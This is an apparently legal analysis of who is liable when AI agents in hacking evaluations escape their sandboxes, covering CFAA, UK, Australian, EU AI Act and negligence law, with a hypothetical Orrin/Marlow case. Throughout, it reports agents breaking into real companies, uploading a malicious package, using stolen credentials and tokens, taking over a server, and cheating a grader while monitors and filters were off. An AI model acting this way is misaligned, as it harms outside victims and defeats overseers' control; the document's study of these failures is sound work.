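In four of the runs, Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company whose name matched a real website. It broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Fifteen systems ran the package, including a security firm's malware scanner. The model used credentials stolen from the firm to get further into its systems. In the last run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when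 it concluded the company was real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. It attributed the open connection in Irregular's test environment to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic most likely started the test runs, while Irregular provided the environment with the open connection. The prompt was Anthropic's, and Anthropic had the transcripts. It also stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, four days before it told Irregular what had happened, so it evidently didn't need Irregular to stop them. In September it described the tests as evaluations "we regularly run before release". ComplexDiscovery identifies Irregular as the operator of the environments, including one that Meta's models used. However, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*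 says that the firm routinely runs evaluations of this sort, which could mean that it started these runs too.

OpenAI's arrangement with Irregular appears to have been different. OpenAI wrote that Irregular was running the tests in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website, and that Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July. So the same environment could have different operators, depending on which AI company was using it.

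If a victim sued Anthropic, the company could argue that an independent contractor had left the connection open. Clients are usually not liable for a contractor's carelessness, although American courts make an exception for inherently dangerous work. But this argument wouldn't address Anthropic's own part in the failure. The company started powerful agents without checking that the environment was sealed, and it acknowledged that such checks and live monitoring could have exposed the problem sooner. Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement is about engineering and doesn't settle how a court would divide the damages.

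Anthropic's later research may have weakened its position. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which would place much of the blame on whoever configured the network. In September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed and concluded that they had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also decided that it had been a mistake to leave some training on appropriate limits out of the final version of Mythos 5. Irregular had no control over the models' training or over how they reasoned and acted.

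Anthropic has since asked firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to seal the test network by default, check that each task has a solution, tell the model what it may not touch, and monitor every run (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). These precautions are sensible, but they also give Anthropic more say over how other firms conduct their tests, so a claimant in a future case could more easily argue that Anthropic shared control.

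### "Provider" and "deployer" under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and releases it or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. A business that uses Orrin's agent would normally be a deployer and Orrin a provider. In an own run, Orrin may be both, because the Act counts supplying a system for one's own use in the EU as putting it into service.

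The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that OpenAI's test used GPT-5.6 Sol alongside an internal research model that the company has not released. OpenAI was already the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol if it had put that model on the EU market, but the internal model is harder to classify.

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company releases a model or puts a system into service. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers its hacking test. If so, the Act would impose no provider or deployer duties for the test, even though OpenAI was using the model under its own authority. Calling a model experimental would be less convincing if the company used it for ordinary internal work. For example, if Orrin's staff used an unreleased agent every day to write the company's software, Orrin would look much more like a deployer.

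The testing exclusion has two possible limits. First, it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which is a poor description of an accidental escape from a sandbox. Second, the Act's preamble suggests that a company's own model is exempt from the rules for released models if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if it does not affect people's rights. An agent that reads strangers' records might fail the last condition, but the preamble only helps courts interpret the Act and does not impose duties by itself.

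A US company that runs a test in the US falls under the EU AI Act's deployer rules only if people use the system's output in the EU. It is unclear whether a break-in at a European company counts as such use. Roles such as deployer determine which regulatory duties apply, but a victim seeking compensation would normally rely on national law, where the lack of a duty under the Act would not prevent a negligence claim.

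### Benefit when cheating does not raise the score

The beneficiary test is hardest to apply when an agent breaks into a system to pass an evaluation and gains nothing by it. OpenAI's agents could already get a perfect score without breaking into Hugging Face, so the break-in didn't give OpenAI a better result. The cheating also made the result less useful as a measure of hacking skill.

Whether the attack helped the agents would matter little in employer liability, because courts look at what the employee was trying to achieve. A salesman who bribes a buyer is acting for his firm even if the buyer had already decided to sign. The agents attacked Hugging Face to try to pass the test, so under the employee comparison the attack was part of the job. Enterprise risk doesn't require a successful result either. OpenAI ran the test to find out what its models could do, and agents attacking the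 wrong target is a typical risk of such testing.

A court can order a company to give up its gains only if it gained something. The most obvious possible gain is the data the agents brought back, including Hugging Face's private code and the CyberGym file that ended up in OpenAI's research environment. A court could order a company to delete such material even if nobody had used it. Courts don't usually make a careless defendant hand over the money it saved by skipping a precaution, which would weaken any argument by Hugging Face that OpenAI had saved money by not building a stronger sandbox.

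The company's gain would be harder to undo if the attack happened during training. If a stolen answer earns an agent a higher score during reinforcement learning, the intrusion helps shape the company's model, and deleting the stolen data would not change that model. To remove the benefit, a court might have to order the company to retrain from an earlier version or give up the model. The company would probably object that one run out of millions had made no measurable difference.

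## Criminal hacking law when no person intended the access

Even if a court treats the attack on Marlow as Orrin's act, it may not be a crime. Hacking offences mostly punish people who meant to enter a computer they had no right to enter, and when a provider's own run goes wrong, only the agent chose the target. Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, concluded that this leaves "nobody to charge". Voss is a software developer, but some lawyers share this worry. By early December 2026, no criminal charges against a provider over these incidents had become public.

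### What the CFAA requires, offence by offence

The CFAA (18 U.S.C. § 1030) contains several offences with different mental elements, some concerning the access and others its consequences.

| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) Taking national security secrets | Knowing | Reason to believe the secrets could harm the US, and wilfully passing them on or keeping them |
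| (a)(2) Obtaining information | Intentional | None stated |
| (a)(3) Entering a non-public federal computer | Intentional | None stated |
| (a)(4) Computer fraud | Knowing | Intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) Sending harmful code or commands | No access needed | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B) Reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| (a)(5)(C) Damage and loss | Intentional | None stated |
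| (a)(6) Trafficking in passwords | No access needed | Knowing, with intent to defraud |
| (a)(7) Extortion | No access needed | Intent to extort |

The offence of obtaining information is the closest fit for a provider's own run. It requires no damage or bad motive, and it covers almost any computer connected to the internet. An Orrin engineer who deliberately copied Marlow's database would face up to a year in prison for a first offence, or up to five years if the data was worth more than $5,000 or the motive was commercial. When an agent copies the database on its own, the other elements of the offence are present, but no person intended the access.

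Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, look to the offence of reckless damage instead. They argue that a company may recklessly disregard a known risk if it tells a powerful model to exploit software, turns off its safeguards and leaves it connected to the internet. That may be a fair description of recklessness, but in this offence only the damage can be reckless, and the access must still be intentional. As Voss puts it, "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." The offence of causing damage and loss also requires intentional access, though it requires no fault about the damage.

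Prosecutors would also have to prove damage, which the CFAA defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying a database impairs neither, but at Hugging Face prosecutors could point to the private code repository that an agent altered and the server that agents took over.

The offence of sending harmful code does not require access, but it does require intentional damage without authorization. OpenAI's engineers knew their agents would send attack code, because that was the test. However, they meant the agents to attack only test machines, which they had permission to attack. Transferred intent, which covers someone who shoots at one person and hits another, does not apply here because the engineers had no guilty intent to transfer.

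The fraud and password offences are even harder to apply. OpenAI's agents passed around other people's access tokens, but the target of their deception was mainly OpenAI's own grader. Failed intrusions are no easier to prosecute. Attempting any of these offences is a crime, but only if the person intended to commit it.

### The student whose worm spread too far

In August 2026 Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA. He compared the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm of 1988, "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

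Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wanted to show how weak network security was. He wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and designed it to spread quietly. It checked whether each computer already had a copy. In case administrators programmed their machines to report a copy falsely, the worm copied itself anyway every seventh time it received that response. The worm made these checks far more often than Morris expected. Machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centers, and the clean-up cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and he received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

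Morris appealed, arguing that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit held that "intentionally" in the offence applied only to the access. The decision also undermines two excuses a provider might offer, that it did not pick out the individual computers and that nobody was typing commands when they were entered, because both were true of Morris and he was still guilty.

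The reply to Schneier is that Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers and built it to exploit flaws and guess passwords. He also released it himself, from a machine at MIT to disguise where it came from, so it did not escape from a lab. OpenAI, by contrast, had told its agents to stay within their tasks and had tried to keep them off the internet. One reader made a similar argument to Schneier, writing that intent would be harder to prove this time and that the conduct looked more like recklessness.

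The worm's code was also good evidence of what Morris wanted, since he had written it. The agents' written reasoning is much weaker evidence of what anyone at OpenAI wanted, because an agent that wrote about "attacking third-party HF" had come up with that plan during the run.

Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021) to support their recklessness theory. In *Bowen*, a court found that the CFAA's intent requirement could be met when a remote software update unintentionally damaged a car. In both cases, however, the accident followed an access the defendant intended, to the computers in *Morris* and to the cars in *Bowen*.

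Congress seems to have required intent deliberately. As the Second Circuit recounted, the 1986 amendments replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the law, and a Senate report explained that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The senators were thinking of someone who stumbles into another person's files, which is very different from 700 agents attacking a company, but the text makes no exception to the intent requirement for large accidents.

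### How a US company acquires a guilty mind

The CFAA's definition of a person includes corporations, so prosecutors could charge Orrin itself, but they would first need somebody whose intent they could attribute to the company.

Convicting a company is easier under American federal law than under English law. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its assistant traffic manager had given to sugar shippers. Under the rule that developed from that case, a company is guilty if an employee commits the crime while doing their job and means, at least partly, to benefit the company. The employee doesn't have to be senior, and the company doesn't have to actually benefit. The company can be guilty even if the employee disobeyed instructions. In 1972 a court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction for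 an illegal boycott after a purchasing agent threatened a supplier, even though his managers had told him not to.

If an Orrin engineer aimed a test agent at Marlow to get a more realistic result, Orrin would therefore be guilty along with the engineer, even if company policy forbade it. But the rule makes an employer guilty only when an employee is guilty, so it doesn't apply when every employee is innocent.

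Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* suggests looking to the models for the missing intent, because they deliberately tried to get into Hugging Face. It draws on Gervais and Nay, who argue that legal intent should depend on how a system functions, not on whether it has a mind. This reasonably describes what the agents did, but it is weak as a route to a conviction because, as Voss points out, the model would have to count as a person before a court could attribute its purpose to OpenAI.

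### Looking away, pooling knowledge and letting a run continue

Prosecutors have some ways to prove a guilty mind when nobody admits to one. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points to wilful blindness, the rule that people can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. In the leading case, a civil dispute called *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer was wilfully blind, which requires believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough.

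OpenAI was not monitoring its agents' reasoning during the July test. To prove that this was wilful blindness, a prosecutor would have to show that someone thought the agents were probably breaking into outside systems and left the monitors off to avoid finding out. The public record doesn't show that. Even with that proof, wilful blindness is a substitute for knowledge, and most of the relevant offences require intentional access. For those offences, a court would also have to infer intent from knowledge, which it might do if the knowledge was near-certain.

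The evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk is stronger. Voss points to the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which OpenAI researchers co-wrote. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the paper's experiments, but 90 of them didn't count because the model had used a different weakness from the assigned one. When OpenAI's usual filters were on, they blocked all of the model's attempts to exploit a weakness. OpenAI therefore had reason to know that agents depart from their instructions and that its filters would stop them. But using the wrong weakness in a test is very different from breaking into another company, and neither result shows that anyone wanted a break-in.

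Above the Law doubts that the test was even criminally reckless. It compares turning off the safeguards to removing a car's brakes for a crash test. The comparison is fair up to a point, but crash tests take place on closed tracks, and it leaves open how carefully OpenAI had isolated its own test.

A company might also be held to know what its employees knew collectively. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several checks at once, and the bank had failed to file the required reports. The court let the jury add together what different employees knew. At OpenAI, one team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in May, and others later prepared a hacking test with reduced safeguards. Together, these facts could mean that the company knew its agents might get out and attack someone.

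But pooling what employees knew can't produce an intention that none of them had. In 2010 another appeals court, in a case against the contractor Science Applications International, refused to combine innocent employees' separate pieces of knowledge into a guilty state of mind. Even if a court followed the earlier case, it would probably have no knowledge to pool, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have known during the attack that Hugging Face was a target.

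A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if someone discovered an intrusion and let it continue. Suppose an Orrin engineer opens a transcript on Saturday, sees Marlow's customer records and gives the agent another day to finish. From then on, a person knows the agent is in Marlow's systems and wants it to continue. Federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, so the engineer could be guilty without personally accessing Marlow's computers. If the engineer just goes home without stopping the run, the case is less certain, because the prosecutor has to argue that failing to act counts as an act.

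The timing seems to rule out this theory for Hugging Face. The attack ended on 13 July, and by OpenAI's account its staff first connected it to their own agents a week later. Many of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, and the reason is still unexplained. An automatic limit would be an innocent explanation, but if a person stopped them after reading about the attack, a prosecutor would want to know why the others ran for another day.

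OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let an evaluation continue after a security alert raises a similar question. Agents had got into the Australian health institute's website about a week earlier. The answer would depend heavily on whether the staff who made the decision knew of a break-in or only knew that agents were using the internet.

### Amazon v. Perplexity and agents with users

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided a case about whether an AI company commits hacking through its agent. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals ruling on the subject. Perplexity, an AI company, sells a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, and in March it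 won an injunction restricting the assistant.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court noted that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon. It ruled out the assistant itself because "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

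The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals. The court reached the same result under California's computer crime law, which a nonprofit has since used to sue OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

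This gives providers little protection when they run agents themselves. If the agent is a tool and its user does the accessing, only OpenAI could be the user who accessed Hugging Face, because it ran the models on its own computers and they didn't act through a customer's browser. OpenAI could respond that no person accessed Hugging Face because nobody chose it, whereas the shopper chose Amazon. Internet Cases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* reads the ruling as confirming that liability requires a link between what a human wanted and what the machine did. That reading would help OpenAI, and so would the rule of lenity.

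The court limited its ruling to Perplexity's assistant and the evidence before it. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that a company that does more to assist its users could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the one accessing the computer. A provider running its own agents is probably well past that line, but crossing it would prove that the provider accessed the computer without proving that it intended to.

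Before the ruling, law professor Orin Kerr had approached the case differently. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) argued that whether someone may use another person's password depends on whose purposes they are serving. An assistant who logs in to collect the boss's email has the boss's permission. Someone who buys a password from an employee and uses it for their own ends has no more authority than someone who stole it. On this test, OpenAI's agents had no authority to use the 14 Hugging Face tokens they found, because they weren't acting for the tokens' owners.

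Kerr also asked whether a shopping site's login marks off a private space or mainly helps the shop keep track of customers. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions suggest that the CFAA protects areas behind some kind of gate and doesn't cover pages open to everyone. Hugging Face's internal servers were clearly private. Reading the London council agendas that agents copied through RubyGems was probably not a crime under the CFAA, even for a person who meant to do it, because the agendas were public.

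These arguments are about who accessed Amazon and whether they had permission. An identified user had told the assistant where to go, so the arguments did not raise the problem prosecutors face when a provider runs the agent itself and no person intended the access. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports law firms' view that no court has yet decided how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

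### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

In the UK, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to do something with the intent of gaining access that the person knows is unauthorised. The intent doesn't have to be directed at any particular computer, so, as in *Morris*, leaving the choice of targets to a program is no excuse. The defendant must still have intended to gain unauthorised access to something. In AISI's July test, staff intended the agents to get into the institute's own simulated networks, and they were entitled to authorise that access.

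Section 3 contains the Act's recklessness offence, which carries up to ten years in prison. It applies to someone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and is reckless about whether the act will impair it. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox, who reports and who answers?* (2026) notes that "doing an act" includes "causing an act to be done", which could cover launching an agent. But the person must know that the act is unauthorised. HSF Kramer explains that the recklessness concerns the harm, and that the offence doesn't seem to cover someone who was unaware of any act against an outside computer.

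The British and American recklessness offences therefore fail for nearly the same reason, but the British one could apply once someone discovers the access. If the engineer at a British Orrin sees that the agent is inside Marlow's systems and leaves it running, the engineer knows the access is unauthorised and may well be reckless about the damage. English law also has a precedent on failing to act. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the danger and then failed to deal with it. No court has applied this to an AI agent, but the engineer's position is clearly similar.

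### Fault in a company's culture under Australian law

Australia's Criminal Code offers a way to convict a company without finding a guilty employee. Its basic hacking offence, section 478.1, still requires that a person cause unauthorised access to restricted data, intend to cause it and know that it is unauthorised. Restricted data means data behind an access control, such as a login.

However, under the Code's broad definition, a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. An employee who launches an agent that breaks into a computer could meet that definition without having chosen the target. The Code also attributes to a company what its employees do within the scope of their jobs.

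Under section 12.3, a company has the necessary intent or knowledge if it authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. Prosecutors can prove this by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture includes the policies and practices of the part of the company where the activity took place, which at an AI company could be the team that runs hacking tests.

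The June intrusion at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare makes this a practical question. The Code can apply when a crime has effects in Australia, but prosecuting a foreign company for conduct entirely abroad requires the attorney-general's consent. A prosecutor would have to show that the unpublished statistics the agents downloaded were behind an access control, not just at an unadvertised address.

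Prosecutors would find it harder to show that the company's culture had permitted hacking. OpenAI would reply that it forbade agents to leave their tasks and that having poor sandboxes doesn't amount to tolerating crime. The answer might depend on what staff did after earlier escapes. If they repeatedly saw agents reach outside systems and restarted the tests without fixing the problem, that would count heavily against the company, but misjudging one warning probably would not. Prosecutors have seldom used the culture provisions, so there is little case law on how much evidence they need. Even so, of the three countries' laws, Australia's comes closest to holding a provider liable when no employee wanted the break-in.

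### Whether the law needs a new offence

In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a potential gap in British law and asks whether, and when, it should be a crime to "negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm". Experts Newman consulted about American law for *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees* (2026) likewise thought that hacking statutes fit such cases poorly because they require intent.

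Voss gives a simpler example, in which someone tells a bot to make as much money as possible and it robs a bank. Voss argues that it can't be right that no crime has taken place, but that charging the bot is no solution. Voss cites a paper in which Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch make the best case they can for punishing AI systems, then conclude that the idea isn't worth the upheaval. The rules for the people and companies behind the bot would have to change instead.

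Criminal law punishes carelessness when legislators consider the harm serious enough. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although investigators found that it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The case shows that careless testing can be made an offence, but also that the employee supervising the machine may be convicted while the company is not charged, and a test agent may have no employee supervising it.

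Cohen and colleagues are more confident in existing law. They also cite Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to hack. But the order doesn't expand the CFAA, as Alston & Bird note. It can make prosecutors keener to bring cases, but they still have to prove intent.

Alston & Bird divides the cases by what the user wanted. A user who orders a hack is guilty in the ordinary way. If the instruction was vague, much depends on how predictable the intrusion was. If the agent does something nobody intended or could have anticipated, intent is very hard to prove, unless the company had ignored earlier warnings or knowingly given the agent too much freedom. This is a sensible guide to where prosecutors would look, but it relies heavily on earlier warnings. Warnings can show that a company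 knew its agents might attack someone, but they don't by themselves show that it wanted them to, and under the CFAA's wording that difference decides most cases. The critics are therefore right that there is a gap in the law, at least for companies that are merely reckless about containing an agent.

To fill this gap in the law, legislators would have to choose between recklessness and negligence. An offence of recklessly running an agent that breaks into someone's computer would require proof that a person responsible for the run knew the agent might escape. Evidence that OpenAI saw an escaped agent in May, for example, would then bear directly on guilt. A negligence offence would cover much more conduct. Anthropic left its test agents connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, and that might be enough for a conviction.

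One argument against making ordinary carelessness a crime is that a company's lawyers might then advise it not to review its past tests for break-ins. Anthropic found its break-ins through such a review, and according to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three organisations affected had not noticed anything. A legislature could reduce the risk of discouraging reviews by offering leniency to companies that report promptly, or by limiting the offence to recklessness. The second option would spare an honest mistake but not a company that had seen its agents escape before and ran the test again unchanged.

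## Compensation: negligence, strict liability and product liability

Marlow can sue Orrin for compensation even if nobody at Orrin wanted the break-in. Marlow's most obvious claim is negligence, which requires duty, breach, causation and a kind of loss that the law compensates. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims against AI developers, partly because it covers models that a company runs internally and never sells.

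Hugging Face would start with advantages that most victims lack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose comments appear in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points out that OpenAI identified itself, publicly described how it had weakened the relevant safeguards, and has plenty of money.

### Duty and purely financial loss

American courts generally impose a duty of care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property. Copying Marlow's database causes neither, because Marlow still has its data. Its losses are investigators' bills, the cost of warning customers and perhaps some lost sales. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and courts in the US and England often refuse to compensate it in negligence.

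The English case Spartan Steel v Martin (1973) shows which financial losses can be recovered in negligence. A contractor carelessly cut a power cable and left a steelworks without electricity for more than 14 hours. The steelworks recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but nothing for four further batches it had no power to make. In 2019 California's Supreme Court likewise rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak emptied the surrounding neighbourhood. Judges worry that if they allowed such claims, one careless act could produce an unlimited number of them.

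That worry has less force when the claimant is the company the agents broke into rather than a bystander. Courts also make exceptions. In Dittman v. UPMC (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue their employer for failing to protect their personal data from hackers, although their losses were financial. But the employer had collected the data from them, whereas Orrin had no dealings with Marlow. A contract would avoid the difficulty, because contract law routinely compensates financial loss. OpenAI was already a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face might be able to rely on a promise in its own terms of service.

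Hugging Face could also argue that the agents damaged its property by altering a code repository and taking over servers that it then had to rebuild. American courts disagree about whether damage to data counts as property damage. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that a company's computers had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped their programming. Three years later an appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. Both cases concerned the wording of insurance policies, so they are only a rough guide to negligence.

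Ramakrishnan would widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model acts much like a human committing a serious wrong. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. Limiting the rule to serious wrongs would also address much of the judges' worry, because it would exclude ordinary software faults that only cost people money. This is still a proposal, and financial loss may be the hardest part of Marlow's case.

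### The warnings before 8 July

The evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack includes what its staff knew before the agents regained internet access on 8 July and what they could have found by looking.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI is known to have been aware |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | The ExploitGym paper reports that agents often captured flags by leaving the assigned route | The researchers who co-wrote it |
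| 13 May | During training, an agent uses someone's exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file | Nobody |
| 26 May | Agents use six more exposed tokens and create a repository on Hugging Face | Nobody |
| Late May | An agent uses a message board and reaches the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to an ExploitGym run | On-call security staff |
| 4–5 July | The package server fails, and an investigation finds that someone has taken it over | Security staff |

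The paper is the weakest of these warnings because it described only what agents did inside a test. The events of May are much closer to the July attack. By OpenAI's account, agents had already used other people's credentials on the same site that they later broke into. OpenAI found no link between those episodes and the July attack, and a court would first ask whether a reasonable company would have noticed the episodes at the time.

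A team noticed the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. Peter Salib, a law professor, says in *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026) that nobody treated this as an alarm. He thinks that would make sense only if staff saw agents trying such things all the time. He also mentions a more innocent possibility, that staff saw one agent leaving messages and didn't realise others were answering. The first explanation would be worse for OpenAI in a negligence claim, because it would mean the hazard was easy to foresee.

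The response to the 27 June alert is harder to excuse. Responders traced the alert to agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They therefore knew which test was involved and roughly what its agents were doing, but they advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the server broke down under the agents' activity. Responders found that it had been taken over with unauthorised administrator-level access, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They blocked the known weakness and brought up a rebuilt server early on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests the next day, and agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuild.

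OpenAI can fairly say that it responded to each problem it understood, and that the leaders in charge of incident response had not heard about the message board. But poor internal communication is a weak defence in negligence, because the test is what a reasonable company would have known and done. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August said that some of the missed signals "could have" led to an earlier response. Its public summary of the same day said they "should have", which is the wording a claimant's lawyer would quote.

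*Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), a barrister's post on the UK Human Rights Blog, is more sympathetic to OpenAI. It argues that the company may not have been negligent if the flaw in its systems was not reasonably evident, and that the publicity will make later escapes easier to foresee. That view is reasonable for a first escape, but it may not apply here because the events of June and early July suggest that there were earlier ones.

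### Missing safeguards and a tested sandbox

OpenAI ran the July test without its usual filters or its monitors of agents' written reasoning. It also left out two protections it offers customers: instructions for agents to stay within bounds, and a model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them.

There was a good reason to leave the filters off. In the ExploitGym researchers' trial, the filters stopped 88.2% of GPT-5.5's attempts before the agent took any action. A claimant could cite this figure to show how safe the July test might have been with filters on, but that safety would have come from blocking most of the test.

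That excuse doesn't apply to the monitors, because reading an agent's reasoning doesn't change its score. OpenAI already monitored many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, so it had the technology and experience running it. The company estimated that its August monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the break-in. This is less damaging to OpenAI than it sounds, because by August it had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack. The July monitors might have been slower to detect the activity or missed it.

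The customer settings fall somewhere between the filters and the monitors. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often agents working on ExploitGym tried to compromise infrastructure outside their task. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold, though the technical report calls these experiments preliminary. OpenAI did not publish how much the same settings would lower agents' scores on the legitimate task, which would help show whether it could have used them in July.

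Claimants may also have trouble using some of this in court. Federal and Californian rules of evidence bar them from using repairs made after an accident to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. Claimants can still use the repairs to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it, and many American courts treat a company's investigation of an accident differently from the repairs that follow.

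OpenAI's main reply is that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. Reasonable care does not require a perfect sandbox. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, calls this sort of account self-serving and argues that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". According to the report OpenAI published after Klonick wrote in July, the flaw in the server was new, but agents had taken over the same server through another unknown flaw less than two weeks earlier. A careful company might have concluded that the server probably had more flaws.

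A defendant can be liable in negligence without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps, and a boy knocked a lamp in, causing an explosion. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the workmen's employer was liable because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable. The same reasoning would cover an agent that breaks into a system by a novel route.

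Industry practice may help OpenAI a little more. Reducing a model's refusals is normal in hacking tests, and Lawfare explains that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But following those standards does not guarantee that a company will avoid liability. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to hear the forecast. Few tugs had working radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

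### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Learned Hand, the judge in The T.J. Hooper, later suggested a formula for such cases in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), where a barge broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. He reasoned that skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

Suppose that monitoring Orrin's hacking tests costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance from 5% to 0.5% of a break-in that costs outsiders $100 million. The expected harm then falls from $5 million to $500,000 a year. Because monitoring costs less than the $4.5 million in expected harm it prevents, leaving it out is careless.

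The answer depends on how likely the accident looked beforehand. In the table below, monitoring always removes nine-tenths of the risk.

| Chance without monitoring | Chance with monitoring | Expected harm avoided | Careless to omit it at $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | $0.9 million | No |
| 2.2% | 0.22% | About $2 million | Borderline |
| 5% | 0.5% | $4.5 million | Yes |
| 10% | 1% | $9 million | Yes |

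If Orrin had never seen an agent escape, it might honestly put the risk at 1% and decide to go without monitoring. Once its staff have had an early warning, by seeing an agent reach the internet, that estimate is no longer reasonable and the same decision becomes careless.

The cost of a precaution includes any damage it does to the test. If Orrin's test gives the public $20 million worth of better safeguards, and filters would make its results useless, using them would cost $20 million to avoid at most $5 million in harm. The formula also applies to each precaution in turn. Once monitoring has cut the risk to 0.5%, a second sandbox that costs $1 million and reduces it to 0.1% saves only another $400,000, so Orrin could leave it out.

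All of these figures are invented, and OpenAI's real costs are not public. Courts seldom do this arithmetic. American judges usually tell juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and English judges weigh the same considerations without multiplying them.

### Whether more care would have prevented the attack

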